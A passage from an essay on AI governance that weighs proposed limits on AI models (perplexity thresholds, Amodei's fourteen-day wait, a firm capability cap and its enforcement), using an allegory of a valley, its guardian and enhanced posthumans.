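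A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the measure for limits on AI models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower.

Perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, would be a poor measure of power for a protective order to use. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, could make a model much better at running a company or planning a campaign without improving its text prediction. The order would also have to cover enhanced humans, and how well they predict text would be a poor guide to their power.

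In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the thresholds do hold developers back until their safeguards are ready. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman also said the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". In a world with posthumans, the limits would then depend on which humans count. If the most enhanced people set the standard, the limit would rise with them and leave the valley further behind every year. If baseline humans set it, the limit would hardly move, and would have to bind enhanced people as well as AIs.

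On the same day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development. His company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to make AI development safer, but would do little for the valley by itself. If each doubling of the gap took a year and required one new model, the gap would reach a millionfold after about twenty doublings, and the waits would delay that by about nine months in total.

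A firm cap would do more, because it would stop the guardian from falling behind. If nobody could become more than ten times as strong as the valley, a guardian twenty times as strong as the valley would stay ahead without having to redesign itself, and the farmers would have a better chance of understanding it. The cap wouldn't restore the valley's power to defend itself, though. In the simple model of combat used earlier, neighbours ten times as strong as the valley could conquer it while losing only a twentieth of what it was worth.

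Someone would still have to enforce the cap. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. A cap would need similar surveillance, because one hidden project could break it for everyone. The cap would also deny posthumans much of what they were promised. The daughter who crossed the ridge to find out how far a mind can go would have to stop at a limit that depended on the people she left behind.
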